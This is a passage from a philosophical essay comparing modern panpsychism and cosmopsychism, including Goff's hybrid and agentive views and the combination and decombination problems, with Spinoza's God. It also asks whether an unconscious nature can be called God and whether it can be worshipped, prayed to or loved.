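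The test bears only indirectly on whether the universe could be conscious. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about where consciousness occurs in the human brain, and they point out that a supporter could give up those claims and keep the theory's mathematical core. The experiment did not test the exclusion rule, which belongs to that core. It also did not test whether a unified mind needs two-way signals, which is an assumption of the argument from the speed of light.

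More tests are under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to compare the two theories in monkeys and mice. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, by another group, describes an experiment to test integrated information theory's prediction that differences in the brain's connections distort how people see space even where there is no neural activity.

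These projects are slow, and there are many theories to test. In 2022, Bayne and Anil Seth listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and two years later Robert Kuhn counted more than 200 theories of all kinds (Bayne, 2025, *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*). Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, describes an article in the journal *Neuron* in which Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argue that grand theories of consciousness have not proved their worth.

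## Panpsychism and the conscious universe compared with Spinoza

Neuroscientists test theories about which brain activity goes with experience. Some philosophers think even a complete theory of this kind would not explain why that activity feels like anything, and they have turned to panpsychism. Their premises differ from Spinoza's, but some of them arrive at a conscious universe much like his God.

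### What physics leaves out

Physicists define mass by what it does. A body with mass attracts other bodies and resists being pushed. They define charge by attraction and repulsion. Bertrand Russell pointed this out in 1927, and Philip Goff describes it as the difference between what matter does and what it is in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* Panpsychists who follow Russell propose that matter *is* experience. On this view, mass is a form of experience, not a separate property that experience accompanies.

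In *Did the universe design itself?* (2018), Goff argues from simplicity that the inner nature of matter involves experience. The only matter whose inner nature we know is the matter in our own brains, and there it involves experience, so the simplest guess is that other matter is similar. This guess rests on a very small and unusual sample, since a brain differs from a stone in almost every way we can check. But the rival guess is that matter has some inner nature other than experience, and several of its supporters admit that they have no clear idea what that nature is.

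The proposal appeals to people who are unhappy with both dualism and physicalism. Dualists treat pain as something beyond brain activity. But if that activity is enough to make you pull your hand off a stove, the pain plays no part in causing the movement. Physicalists say that pain is nothing more than brain activity as science describes it, but then it is hard to see why it hurts. If pain is what the brain activity is in itself, it does cause your hand to move, and nobody has to derive it from physics.

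Some philosophers deny that physics leaves anything out, because they think that if you know everything mass does, you know what mass is. Goff replies that this leads to a regress. To understand fragility, you have to know what breaking is. If breaking is also only a tendency to cause something else, and so on without end, nobody could understand what anything is. Perhaps we can define things only in relation to one another, as we define chess pieces by how they move and capture one another. A panpsychist will object that a chess piece is also made of something, such as wood, which its role in the game doesn't describe.

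### The combination problem

If electrons have experiences, these are presumably very simple. Human experiences are complex, and it is unclear how one larger subject could be made up of many small ones. Philosophers call this the combination problem. William James raised it in 1890, but Marshall (2025), in *What is it like to be the universe?*, notes that Leibniz had made the same point in 1676, the year he met Spinoza. Leibniz was arguing that the world has no soul, because "a soul cannot be an entity by aggregation".

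*Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (Gambini, 2025) follows David Chalmers in dividing the problem into three questions. How do many subjects become one? How do simple qualities produce everything from the smell of coffee to a toothache? And why is our experience structured so differently from the brain? A visual scene, for example, looks smooth although the brain consists of separate cells.

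An argument that many panpsychists use against physicalism also creates a problem for panpsychism. They imagine a "zombie", a creature physically identical to you but with no experience, and conclude that physical facts alone do not produce experience. Goff points out that we can just as easily imagine a creature whose particles all have experiences while the creature as a whole has none. If the first case refutes physicalism, the second refutes the view that your experience is nothing more than the experiences of your particles. A gap remains between the particles' experiences and yours, although Goff thinks it is smaller than the gap between physical facts and experience, because there is experience on both sides.

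A panpsychist could add a basic law of nature by which a new mind appears whenever particles have the right arrangement. But if the particles already account for everything your body does, the new mind isn't needed to cause any of it, which is the same problem dualists face.

Gambini looks for a solution in quantum entanglement. Two entangled particles can have a definite total spin although neither has a definite spin of its own, so the pair has a property that does not come from its members. He proposes that when two very simple subjects become entangled, they merge into one, which would leave no separate subjects to add together. This could explain human minds only if the brain has robust entangled states that affect which neurons fire, and Gambini makes his conclusion conditional on finding them.

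### Starting from the whole

Cosmopsychists start from the universe instead of particles. Many build on the work of Jonathan Schaffer, who defends *priority monism*, the view that the cosmos is the one basic thing. Tables, stars and particles all exist, but they depend on the whole. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) distinguishes this from *existence monism*, the view that only one thing exists.

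Schaffer (2010) argues partly from physics. We cannot reconstruct an entangled pair from facts about each particle, and he thinks there is good evidence that the whole cosmos is entangled. He also argues that matter might be divisible without end. There would then be no smallest parts for everything else to depend on, but there would still be a whole.

Schaffer's third argument appeals to common sense. As O'Conaill and Tahko (2012) explain in *On the Common Sense Argument for Monism*, he takes ordinary objects to be arbitrary portions of the cosmos, and holds that arbitrary portions depend on the whole they come from. This is plausible for the left half of a lawn, which we mark off as we please, but much less so for a cat, which holds together and moves around whether or not anyone marks it off.

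Other critics deny that there must be a single whole. In *Monism*, Baron and Tallant (2016) appeal to "island universes", usually understood as regions with no connection in space or time. If there were two of them, it is hard to see what single thing both would depend on. Calosi argues that the case from entanglement could also fail if the basic physical thing is the quantum wavefunction, the mathematical object physicists use to describe entangled systems.

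Schaffer's arguments are not about minds, and his cosmos need not be conscious. Cosmopsychists add the claim that it is conscious. In Goff's version, the basic physical things are fields that fill the universe, and particles are local disturbances in them. He holds that these fields are one enormously complicated experience, which the universe has, and that physicists describe the structure of this experience.

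Yujin Nagasawa, who developed a version of cosmopsychism with Khai Wager, arrives at it through an analogy with religion, summarised in Closer To Truth's *Cosmopsychism*. A polytheist believes in many gods, while a pantheist believes in one divine thing that includes everything. If we replace divinity with experience, pantheism becomes cosmopsychism, and the consciousness of the cosmos is more fundamental than the consciousness of individuals. The analogy helps us find the position but doesn't give us a reason to believe it. *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism* gives a better reason, which is that cosmopsychists avoid both the combination problem and the trouble with endlessly divisible matter.

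Itay Shani also holds that cosmic consciousness underlies all lesser subjects. Shani traces the idea to the Upanishads in *Cosmopsychism and Non-Śankaran Traditions of Hindu Non-dualism*. In *Beyond Combination*, Shani and Keppler give the idea a physical basis in stochastic electrodynamics, a theory in which a random electromagnetic field fills all of space.

### The decombination problem

Suppose you are playing cards with a friend. She is looking at the seven of hearts, and you are wondering what she has. If a cosmic mind includes everything, it includes both her view of the card and your wondering. But you wonder only because you cannot see the card, and a mind that sees it can hardly wonder about it as you do. So either the cosmic mind does not have your experience as you have it, or it does not include everything.

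The decombination problem is how one all-inclusive subject could contain or give rise to many limited ones. *The Privacy of First-Personal Perspective* (Blog of the APA, 2025) gives the example of two people who look at the same red flower but cannot share a perspective on it. It also reports a version by the philosopher Miri Albahari, who named the problem. She argues that a cosmic subject could have your perspective only as part of what it experiences, not *as* a perspective. Similarly, a novelist can know what a character is ignorant of without being ignorant of it herself.

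Another, more basic problem is that we can imagine a conscious universe with no other minds, so something has to explain why ours contains billions. Conscious Entities' *Cosmopsychism and the Blobject* (2015) calls the supposed advantage of working from the top down an illusion. Goff partly agrees, saying that cosmopsychists avoid the combination problem only by having "pushed the lump to another part of the carpet".

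One way out is to deny that there really are many minds. Leidenhag (2022), in *Panpsychism and God*, says the Indian philosopher Śaṅkara considered individual selves neither real nor unreal, and our belief in them a kind of ignorance. He wanted to free people from this illusion, not to explain consciousness. But even if you and your friend only seem to be separate, the card game still seems different from your chair than from hers.

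In *Panpsychism and the Inner-Outer Gap Problem*, Albahari rejects the assumption that basic consciousness belongs to a subject with a point of view. She blames this assumption for both the combination and the decombination problems. If the cosmos has no point of view, it can't have one that conflicts with yours. But without a cosmic subject, the consciousness at the basis of the world would not belong to anyone, which is not what most people have in mind when they ask whether God is conscious.

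In 2018 Goff simply accepted that one subject can be part of another. He said that we cannot imagine this, but that we cannot imagine four-dimensional spacetime either, and that is no reason to reject general relativity. Hunt (2026), in *God, Fine-tuning and the Multiverse*, tries to explain how it could work using integrated information theory. On his account, the universe integrates all the information in your brain and a great deal more, so its experience differs from yours although it includes the same information. Tononi's exclusion rule forbids two overlapping minds, so Hunt needs a version of the theory without it. He has shown only that the two experiences could differ, not whether the universe also wonders about the things you wonder about.

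### Goff's hybrid view

Goff's more recent answer, which he calls hybrid cosmopsychism, is that the universe stops having an experience when you start having it. The account goes as follows:

1. At first the universe is the only subject, and the fields of physics are its experience.
2. By a basic law of nature, a new subject comes into existence wherever matter meets certain conditions, as it does in a working brain. Scientists have to discover what these conditions are.
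3. The new subject takes over experiences that the universe was having in that place. Goff compares this to a witch who gives her headaches to passers-by. The passer-by gets the very headache that the witch had, not a new one just like it.
4. By a second law, the subject takes over only those aspects of the experience that match the brain's large-scale information structure. Goff calls this "thinning". Imagine that someone sees a lake with trees around it and birds overhead. After a transfer, she might see only the lake, while someone else sees the trees and birds.
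5. When the subject ceases to exist, perhaps at death, its experiences return to the universe.

This solves the card problem because your wondering belongs to you and not to the universe, so no mind has to see the card and wonder about it at the same time. For the same reason, the universe does not hold everyone's contradictory opinions. The view also fits with physics. The fields behave as they would have anyway, and only the owner of some of their properties changes, so your experiences have effects without any new force in the brain.

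Goff argues that the same account would not work for conscious particles. If six of your brain states, including a pain and an itch, were arranged in a circle, you would not thereby experience a circle. Likewise, if you took over the experiences of many particles, you would have many tiny experiences with no structure. The universe's experience, by contrast, already has structure, so thinning it can preserve some of that structure.

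The laws are the weak point, because Goff chooses them so that exactly the right minds appear, and a dualist could do the same. He replies that dualists need two kinds of basic property and he needs only one, and that if dualism were true, we should expect matter to behave unusually in conscious brains, which it does not seem to do. These are real advantages. It is less clear that an experience can pass from one subject to another, because if a headache has to hurt someone in particular, the witch's headache and the passer-by's are two headaches, however alike they are.

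The view also denies the cosmic mind many experiences, so the universe would be conscious but not all-knowing. On one version of the conditions, which Goff bases on integrated information theory, every proton could count as a subject too. He considers the worry that the universe would then have no experiences left, and answers that it would keep those of the fields in between.

### A universe with purposes

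In 2017 Goff wrote that the universe's consciousness was probably "simply a mess", since intelligence comes from natural selection and the universe has not gone through it. Marshall thinks much more highly of the universe's consciousness, partly because of mystics' reports. Jean Houston recalled that when she was six, sitting on a windowsill in Brooklyn, she seemed to know everything and to *be* everything. Marshall warns that the imagery in such reports may come from a person's culture, and that researchers may pick the accounts they like. Houston could also have had the same experience if the universe felt nothing, so it is weak evidence that the universe is conscious.

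Goff has since changed his mind because of fine-tuning, the discovery that life is possible only if certain numbers in physics fall within a narrow range. One such number, which measures the strength of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, is 0.007. If it had been 0.006 or less, the universe would have contained only hydrogen, and if it had been 0.008 or more, the hydrogen would have fused into heavier elements. Either way, there would have been no complex chemistry. If gravity had been slightly stronger, a typical star would have burned for about 10,000 years instead of 10 billion, too short a time for complex life to evolve.

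Any exact value would have been improbable, so improbability alone does not call for an explanation. Goff compares the numbers to pebbles on a beach. Every arrangement is unlikely, but we look for an explanation only if the pebbles spell a word. He thinks the numbers also call for an explanation, because they allow for life, and life is objectively valuable.

Goff concludes that the universe chose the numbers in the laws of physics. On this view, which he calls *agentive cosmopsychism*, the universe recognises what is good and acts on it, and the laws describe the limits of what it can do. In the first 10⁻⁴³ of a second, a period we know very little about from current physics, it could set the numbers in the laws but could not change their general form. It must also have been able to foresee the results, since life took billions of years to appear. Goff admits that this foresight makes the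 theory considerably more complicated. But he can explain why there is so much suffering in a universe that aims at the good by saying that it did the best it could with limited powers.

Many physicists prefer to suppose that there are a great many universes with different physical constants, so that some were bound to suit life. In *Purposeful universe*, Goff says he used to agree. He now compares this reasoning to walking into a casino, seeing a woman win at roulette again and again, and concluding that the casino must be full. More players make it more likely that *someone* will win, but not that she will. Hunt makes the same point with probabilities. Other universes would not make *this* one any more likely to suit life, so the fact that it does is not evidence for them. A defender could answer that we were bound to find ourselves in whichever universe suited life. That would be like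 having a guide who takes you straight to a winning table, wherever it is, in which case a full casino would be a reasonable guess.

Hunt proposes that the universe is conscious only while the physical constants keep their current values, so it holds them steady to survive, which also benefits us. But this does not explain why the constants suited life in the first place, and Tononi's measure of consciousness may give the universe as a whole a value of zero.

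Spinoza would have rejected the whole argument. He held that nothing could have been otherwise, so the numbers could not have had other values. He also thought that people call things good because of how those things affect them.

### Is this just theism?

Parrish (2022), in *Philip Goff’s Cosmopsychism*, objects that Goff's theory is a version of theism and is no simpler than belief in a perfect God. The first objection is hard to answer, because in Goff's theory the universe foresees the consequences of its choices, judges correctly what is good, and helped to set the laws of nature. Goff also allows that it may have existed outside space and time before the Big Bang. More recently, in *A God of Limited Power*, he has used the word "God" himself, defending "a good God of limited power". But a God who is the physical universe and cannot prevent earthquakes is very different from the God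 of most churches.

The second charge is only partly right. A traditional theist believes in the universe and in an immaterial being who made it, while Goff believes in the universe and attributes some mental properties to it. If simplicity means believing in as few things and as few kinds of thing as possible, Goff's view is simpler than traditional theism.

But Goff also uses another standard, from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, by which zero and infinity are simpler than the numbers in between. This is why scientists assumed that light was infinitely fast until they had evidence against it. By that standard, an unlimited God is simpler than a limited one. Goff accepts this but rejects the unlimited God because of suffering. The limits on his universe are also as complicated as the laws of physics. He can answer that theists believe in those laws too, but a theist can say that God chose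 them, while Goff has to treat most of them as brute facts. His theory posits fewer beings than theism and fits better with suffering, but it leaves more unexplained.

### Whether Spinoza was a cosmopsychist

Spinoza's view differs from both kinds of panpsychism on most of the main points:

| | Spinoza | Micro-level panpsychism | Cosmopsychism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fundamental? | One substance, which has no parts | Particles or other very small things | The universe as a whole |
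| Does mind explain matter? | No, and matter does not explain mind | Yes, experience is what matter is | Yes, in Goff's version |
| Is the whole a subject? | It has a mind, the infinite intellect, but that is a mode | Not usually | Yes, though Albahari rejects a cosmic subject |
| Does the whole have purposes? | No | Not usually | Goff used to doubt it and now thinks so |
| How do finite minds arise? | As parts of the infinite intellect, each the idea of a body | From smaller minds, by combination or by a law | From the cosmic mind, by division or by a law |

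Leidenhag calls Spinoza's view "something like a dual-aspect cosmopsychism". "Dual-aspect" is right, because Spinoza thinks that mind and body are one thing conceived in two ways. But Leidenhag also says that Spinoza's God becomes physically extended by thinking about itself, and Spinoza denies that bodies exist because God first thought of them (E2p6c). Spinoza also could not accept Russell's starting point, that physics leaves out what matter is in itself. For Spinoza, extension is an attribute, so it already expresses what substance is and leaves no gap for experience to fill. Even if there were a gap, he could not fill it with anything mental, because he holds that one attribute cannot explain another.

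"Cosmopsychism" is a more doubtful label for Spinoza's view. Schaffer's cosmos has parts and is more fundamental than they are, while Spinoza's substance has no parts. Spinoza does have a whole made up of bodies, "the face of the whole universe", but it is an infinite mode and therefore not fundamental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Monism* describes Jonathan Bennett's field reading of Spinoza as existence monism. If Bennett is right, Spinoza is even further from Schaffer, because only one thing would exist.

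Spinoza is closest to modern cosmopsychism on the question of why anything exists. In *Should panpsychists be Christians?* (2023), Goff argues that something must explain its own existence, and that this could be the conscious universe. He says a self-explaining thing would be the opposite of a square circle, whose nature explains why it does *not* exist. Spinoza uses the same example in his proof of God's existence (E1p11). But Goff thinks we have no positive idea of what a self-explaining thing would be like, while Spinoza thinks we have adequate knowledge of God's essence (E2p47).

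Goff and Spinoza differ more sharply about your card game. Goff holds that your wondering is not in the cosmic mind, whereas Spinoza holds that every idea you have is also God's, so Spinoza faces the full decombination problem. He can explain your ignorance of the card as he explains Paul's mistake about Peter, by saying that your mind lacks an idea that God has. But wondering about the card also feels like something, and that feeling doesn't seem to be merely the lack of an idea.

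The combination problem is easier for Spinoza because he only has to explain how simple ideas make up a complex one, not how many subjects become one subject. But he avoids the modern problem partly by leaving out experience, which gives rise to it.

Cosmopsychism requires a single thing that is both fundamental and conscious. In Spinoza's system, substance is fundamental, but the mind of the whole of nature is the infinite intellect, a mode that depends on substance as a human mind does. Thought is an attribute, so thinking is as fundamental as anything can be, but extension is an attribute too, and a power of thinking is not the same as a subject that has experiences. Spinoza was a panpsychist who believed in a cosmic mind but did not make that mind the basis of everything else. On Roelofs's reading, substance itself has all the experiences, which would make Spinoza a cosmopsychist, but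 Spinoza never says that substance has them.

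## Whether an unconscious nature can be called God

Suppose a woman whose child is ill prays to "God or Nature". If nature is not conscious, nobody hears her. A conscious nature may hear her, but if Spinoza is right that God acts from necessity and without purposes, it still won't step in to cure the child. So what she can hope for depends on more than whether nature is conscious, and the same may be true of whether nature deserves to be called God.

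Readers have argued about that name since Spinoza's lifetime. Most call him a pantheist, some an atheist and some a panentheist.

### Pantheist or panentheist

The Irish writer John Toland may have coined the word "pantheism", around 1705, from the Greek for "all" and "God". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pantheism* defines pantheism positively as the view that God is identical with the cosmos, and negatively as the rejection of any view that God is distinct from the universe. Panentheists hold that the universe is in God but that God is more than the universe.

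Melamed (2018), in *Cohen, Spinoza and the Nature of Pantheism*, gives two precise ways to distinguish pantheism from panentheism. In the first, pantheists hold that God and finite things depend on each other, while panentheists hold that finite things depend on God but not the reverse. In the second, pantheists hold that God is the totality of bodies and minds, while panentheists hold that God also includes something beyond them.

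Spinoza is a panentheist on both tests. Nothing can exist or be conceived without God (E1p15), but God, as a substance, depends on nothing else. God also has infinitely many attributes, of which we know only thought and extension, so God is more than bodies and minds. In a note to chapter 6 of the *Treatise*, Spinoza says that by "Nature" he means matter and infinitely many other things. In *Spinoza's 'Atheism', the Ethics and the TTP* (2020), Melamed concludes that God is identical with Nature in Spinoza's broad sense but goes far beyond nature in our sense. The label therefore depends partly on what "nature" means, and anyone who uses the word in Spinoza's broad sense can still call him a pantheist.

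Petrufová Joppová (2023), in *Spinoza's Model of God*, finds pantheism in Spinoza's system as a whole and panentheism in his account of how finite things are related to God. Rozenberg (2026), in *Pantheism and Panentheism in Spinoza and Kabbalah*, asks whether these labels are enough to distinguish Spinoza from the Jewish mystics of the Kabbalah. He thinks the more important difference is how each explains the origin of finite things from an infinite source. For Moses Cordovero, they flow from God in an ordered series, while for Isaac Luria, God must first contract or withdraw. In Spinoza, nothing withdraws, but causation still runs one way within a single substance, from natura naturans to natura naturata. This one-way dependence is the better reason for calling Spinoza a panentheist, because it doesn't rely on attributes that nobody can know.

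Calling Spinoza a panentheist can mislead, though. Michael Levine, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pantheism*, counts panentheism as a variety of theism, in which God is a person with a mind. Spinoza is not a panentheist in that sense. His God is larger than our world because of attributes other than thought, which give us no extra reason to think that God is conscious.

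### God in name only

Lambertus van Velthuysen, a Dutch defender of Descartes, complained in a letter about the *Treatise* that Spinoza secretly introduced atheism, "or at least imagines a God who cannot move men to reverence". The charge of atheism was common. Melamed shows that people in this period used "atheist" very loosely, and that many Protestants thought of the Pope as the chief of the Catholic atheists. Velthuysen's second charge is more interesting, because there he allows that Spinoza believed in something and questions whether anyone could revere it.

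The same charge set off the "pantheism controversy" of the 1780s. In 1780 the dramatist Gotthold Ephraim Lessing told the philosopher Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi that he knew no true philosophy except Spinoza's. Lessing died the next year. In 1785 Jacobi published his correspondence with Lessing's friend Moses Mendelssohn about the remark, and many German intellectuals joined the quarrel.

Jacobi thought Spinoza was the most consistent of rationalists, who never gave up the principle that nothing comes from nothing. He also thought that following reason as far as Spinoza did leads to atheism, and that the only escape was a leap of faith. He compared the pious language of some Spinozists to froth, good for blowing "the most beautiful bubbles", and said that committed atheists should not hide behind it. Mendelssohn answered that Lessing could have held a purified pantheism, in which the world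 exists as thoughts in God's mind, and that this hardly differs from ordinary belief in God. But that defence gives God a mind, so neither Mendelssohn nor Jacobi was defending a God without one.

Schopenhauer, in *Parerga and Paralipomena* (1851), objects instead to what the word "God" means here. He argues that we start from the world, so calling it God either explains something familiar by something less familiar or just adds "a superfluous synonym" for "world". If we started from God, we would learn something from being told that God is the world, because that would explain something unknown by something more familiar. His objection also applies to the architect Frank Lloyd Wright's remark, quoted in Philosophy Break's *Pantheism*, that he believed in God but spelled it "Nature". Richard Dawkins makes the point more rudely in *The God Delusion*, where he calls pantheism "sexed-up Atheism".

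This works against Wright better than against Spinoza. Spinoza starts from God, and he complains that other philosophers went wrong by starting with the objects of the senses (E2p10s). His God is also more than a synonym for the world, because one can believe in the world and still deny that it is an indivisible substance that exists necessarily. Melamed asks why Spinoza would have laboured over proofs of God's existence if he only meant nature, whose existence nobody doubts. Spinoza answered Velthuysen in a similar way, asking who could be cunning enough to give so many strong arguments for something he thought false.

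Spinoza's use of "God" does add something, but what it adds is mostly metaphysics. An atheist could accept an indivisible, necessary substance and still see no reason to call it divine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God and Other Ultimates* calls this the "problem of divinity": even if everything is one, does the One qualify as God?

Melamed replies that we should not let one religious tradition set the standard. In the early eighteenth century, David Nieto, a rabbi in London, taught that God and nature are the same, and some people complained. Zvi Hirsch Ashkenazi, perhaps the leading rabbinic authority in Europe, wrote that he could not understand the complaint, since the Kabbalah had long taught this. It did not occur to him to suspect atheism. The case shows that identifying God with nature is compatible with piety. It is weaker evidence that piety is compatible with an unconscious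 God, because Jews who accepted the Kabbalah also prayed every day and presumably believed that God heard them. The medieval philosopher Maimonides, who refused to ascribe any human perfection to God, is a closer precedent, but he meant that God is beyond our concepts, not that God is aware of nothing.

### Divinity without a mind

In 1929 Rabbi Herbert Goldstein of New York cabled Albert Einstein to ask whether he believed in God. Einstein replied that he believed in Spinoza's God, who reveals himself in the lawful harmony of the world, and not in a God who concerns himself with the fates and actions of human beings. He did not explain in the cable why a harmony that cares about nobody should count as a God.

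Levine tries to supply a reason. He accuses Schopenhauer of changing the meaning of the pantheist's words. A pantheist who says that everything forms a divine Unity means more than the empty truth that everything is everything. Levine thinks that even if everything consists of one substance, this matters to religion only if the unity is partly a matter of value, for instance if goodness holds the whole together, as in Fichte's moral world order. To call such a whole divine is to call it holy, and people find it holy because they experience it that way, just as theists do with their God. Levine sees no reason to add that it must be a person, a requirement that would rule out Spinoza and the Taoist sage Lao Tzu by definition.

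The appeal to experience is the weak part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we should expect people to feel reverence because they think something is divine, rather than the other way round. If pantheism were only a matter of feeling, pantheists would differ from atheists only as art lovers differ from people who don't care for art. So Levine needs the value to be real, and he does say that pantheists tend to believe in objective right and wrong.

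That position is respectable but hard to attribute to Spinoza. In the *Ethics*, "good" and "bad" describe how things compare with one another or affect us, and they don't correspond to anything in substance itself (E4 preface). Spinoza's God is perfect in the sense of being completely real. Levine's view and Spinoza's both allow for a God without a mind, but Levine's requires the universe to be good, while Spinoza's requires only that it be infinite and necessary.

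### A universe that is a person

In *The Personal Pantheist Conception of God*, Forrest instead treats pantheism as a kind of theism in which the universe is itself a conscious agent. His premise is what he calls "properly anthropomorphic metaphysics", which he offers as a rival to scientific naturalism. Spinoza would have taken the word "anthropomorphic" as an admission of the mistake he mocked with his talking triangle, that of modelling God on oneself. But Forrest's God has an obvious advantage for the woman with the sick child, because she has somebody to address.

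Asha Lancaster-Thomas builds on Forrest while keeping to naturalism. She suggests that God is personal, that God is the universe, and that God's mental states are only physical events. She argues that a God worthy of worship would be physical, because physical existence best explains causal power. But such a mind would need a physical basis, and the universe as a whole does not seem to be organised in a way that would provide one.

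Coleman (2019), in *Personhood, consciousness, and god*, separates personhood from consciousness, though the two are usually conflated in this debate. He argues that a self consists of mental contents with a felt quality, such as a pain or a colour, and that the same contents can exist unconsciously. If so, the universe could be a person without being conscious. This removes one objection to pantheism, but it wouldn't help anyone who prays, since a person who is never aware of anything can't hear a prayer.

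### What people can ask of each God

Levine thinks that worship and prayer don't suit pantheists, because people direct both at a being they take to be conscious, personal and superior to themselves, and his Unity is not such a being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects less to worship. It points out that people worship money, fashion and the State without supposing that a spirit lives in them, though saying that people worship such things is usually a criticism.

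Awe is easier to defend, whether or not Spinoza recommended it, because people can feel awe at something immense, such as a clear night sky, without believing it is conscious. Maimonides distinguished awe at something sublime from fear of a judge who punishes, and thought only awe was fit for people who understand God. Melamed finds this awe in Spinoza, who told Boxel that there is no proportion between the finite and the infinite, so the greatest creature is as far from God as the least. Steven Nadler denies that Spinoza recommends awe of any kind.

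Petitionary prayer requires a God with agency, one who can act differently because someone asked, and consciousness is only a part of that. The nineteenth-century German pantheist Gustav Fechner, who believed that the universe is conscious, thought it makes perfect sense to petition it, and that we need not even speak, since we already exist within the mind we are addressing. But Spinoza's God could be conscious and still grant nothing, because nothing could have happened otherwise (E1p33).

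Gratitude to an unconscious nature is a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people feel grateful to a college or a country, beyond any feeling for particular individuals. But a college consists of people, many of whom meant to do its students good. If nobody meant to give us sunlight, we can be glad of it, but it is less clear that we can thank anyone for it. Love depends less on such intentions. Wordsworth called himself a lover of nature, and Byron thought he could love his country without loving his countrymen.

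Pantheism has the advantage, however, on the problem of evil. The usual argument is that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would prevent all preventable evil, yet the world contains some. Levine points out that a pantheist who denies that God is such a being has nothing to explain. Some critics reply that if God is good and God is everything, then everything should be good. Levine answers that a whole can be divine without each of its parts being so. Spinoza gives a blunter explanation, which he does not present as a consolation. When people ask why God did not make everyone reasonable, he answers that God did not lack the material to create everything, from the highest degree of perfection to the lowest (E1 appendix).

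If the universe is a conscious agent, we can again ask why it allows suffering, unless, as Goff proposes, its power is limited. The question may even be harder to answer if we are part of God. The thirteenth-century Kabbalist Moses de León argued that punishment after death cannot be severe, because human spirits are literally in God and it would not be fitting for God to hurt himself. By the same reasoning, a God who contains us and feels what we feel has both a selfish and a kind reason to prevent toothache. Since toothache is common, this God either cannot prevent it or does not understand what is happening.

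### Loving a God who does not love back

Spinoza says that anyone who loves God cannot strive to have God love him in return (E5p19). He argues that God has no passions and so, strictly speaking, loves nobody. To want God's love is therefore to want God to be something other than God. People are saddened when they imagine the destruction of what they love (E3p19), so someone who loves God and wants to be loved back wants something that would sadden him, which Spinoza thinks nobody strives for.

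The proof shows at most that the wish for God to love us is confused. People often have confused wishes, and many believers do want God to love them. Spinoza can reply that these believers love an imagined God who might be moved, and that their wish fades as they come to understand what God is.

Spinoza also has to explain why this one-sided love is worth having. He argues that when we understand one of our own emotions, we take joy in understanding it, because understanding is something the mind does by its own power. Since everything depends on God, the idea of God as cause accompanies this joy. He defines love as joy accompanied by the idea of its cause, so the more we understand ourselves, the more we love God (E5p15). Any real understanding can produce this love, without a special experience.

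This love has practical advantages over others. Spinoza thinks that most unhappiness comes from loving things that change and that we can never fully possess (E5p20s). A lover can leave and money can run out, but God is eternal. One person's love of God takes nothing from anyone else's, so it involves no jealousy, and it grows stronger when we imagine others sharing it (E5p20). Understanding also weakens grief, because we are less sad about losing something once we see that we could not have kept it, just as nobody pities a baby for being unable to talk (E5p6s). In the *Treatise*, Spinoza admits that this will seem hollow to a "man of the flesh", who finds nothing in it to touch or eat.

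If God causes everything, then God causes a child's illness, and the child's mother might reasonably hate God for it. Spinoza answers that insofar as we understand the causes of our sadness, it stops being a passion and so stops being sadness (E5p18s). That is too strong, since a doctor may understand exactly why her own child is dying and be no less miserable. Elsewhere he makes the weaker claim that if the love of God does not remove harmful emotions altogether, it at least makes them the smallest part of the mind (E5p20s). That is believable for some people some of the time, and it would be a real benefit.

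Up to this point, Spinoza never mentions whether God feels anything. His argument depends on a world that we can understand and people who enjoy understanding it. He later adds that our intellectual love is part of God's love of himself, but someone could reject this claim and keep the benefits.

### A cosmic mind that does not care

A conscious universe might still be confused. Perhaps it has every sensation at once and understands none of them. Goff once thought that the universe's experience was probably a mess of this sort. Such a mind would give us no reason to worship it. Mice are conscious, and that is a reason not to hurt them, but nobody thinks it makes them holy. If the universe were suffering, we should pity it and perhaps ask whether we could help.

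The cosmic mind might also understand everything and be indifferent. If it could cure the sick child but only watched, it would be worse than an unconscious nature, which cannot be callous. If it could not intervene, the mother would still have a witness, which is all she would gain from consciousness alone. Some people would find comfort in that. But it would be strange to be devoted to a witness who does not care. We could still be in awe of how much it knew, as we might be in awe of the size of an unconscious universe.

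A conscious universe would also have to be good to deserve worship in the ordinary sense, and able to act on that goodness to answer prayers. Forrest's agent might meet these conditions, but it would then be responsible for the illness. Spinoza's kind of love requires neither goodness nor the power to act on it, so a person who loved God in his way would have no reason to stop if she learned that nature felt nothing, or that it felt everything and took no notice of her.
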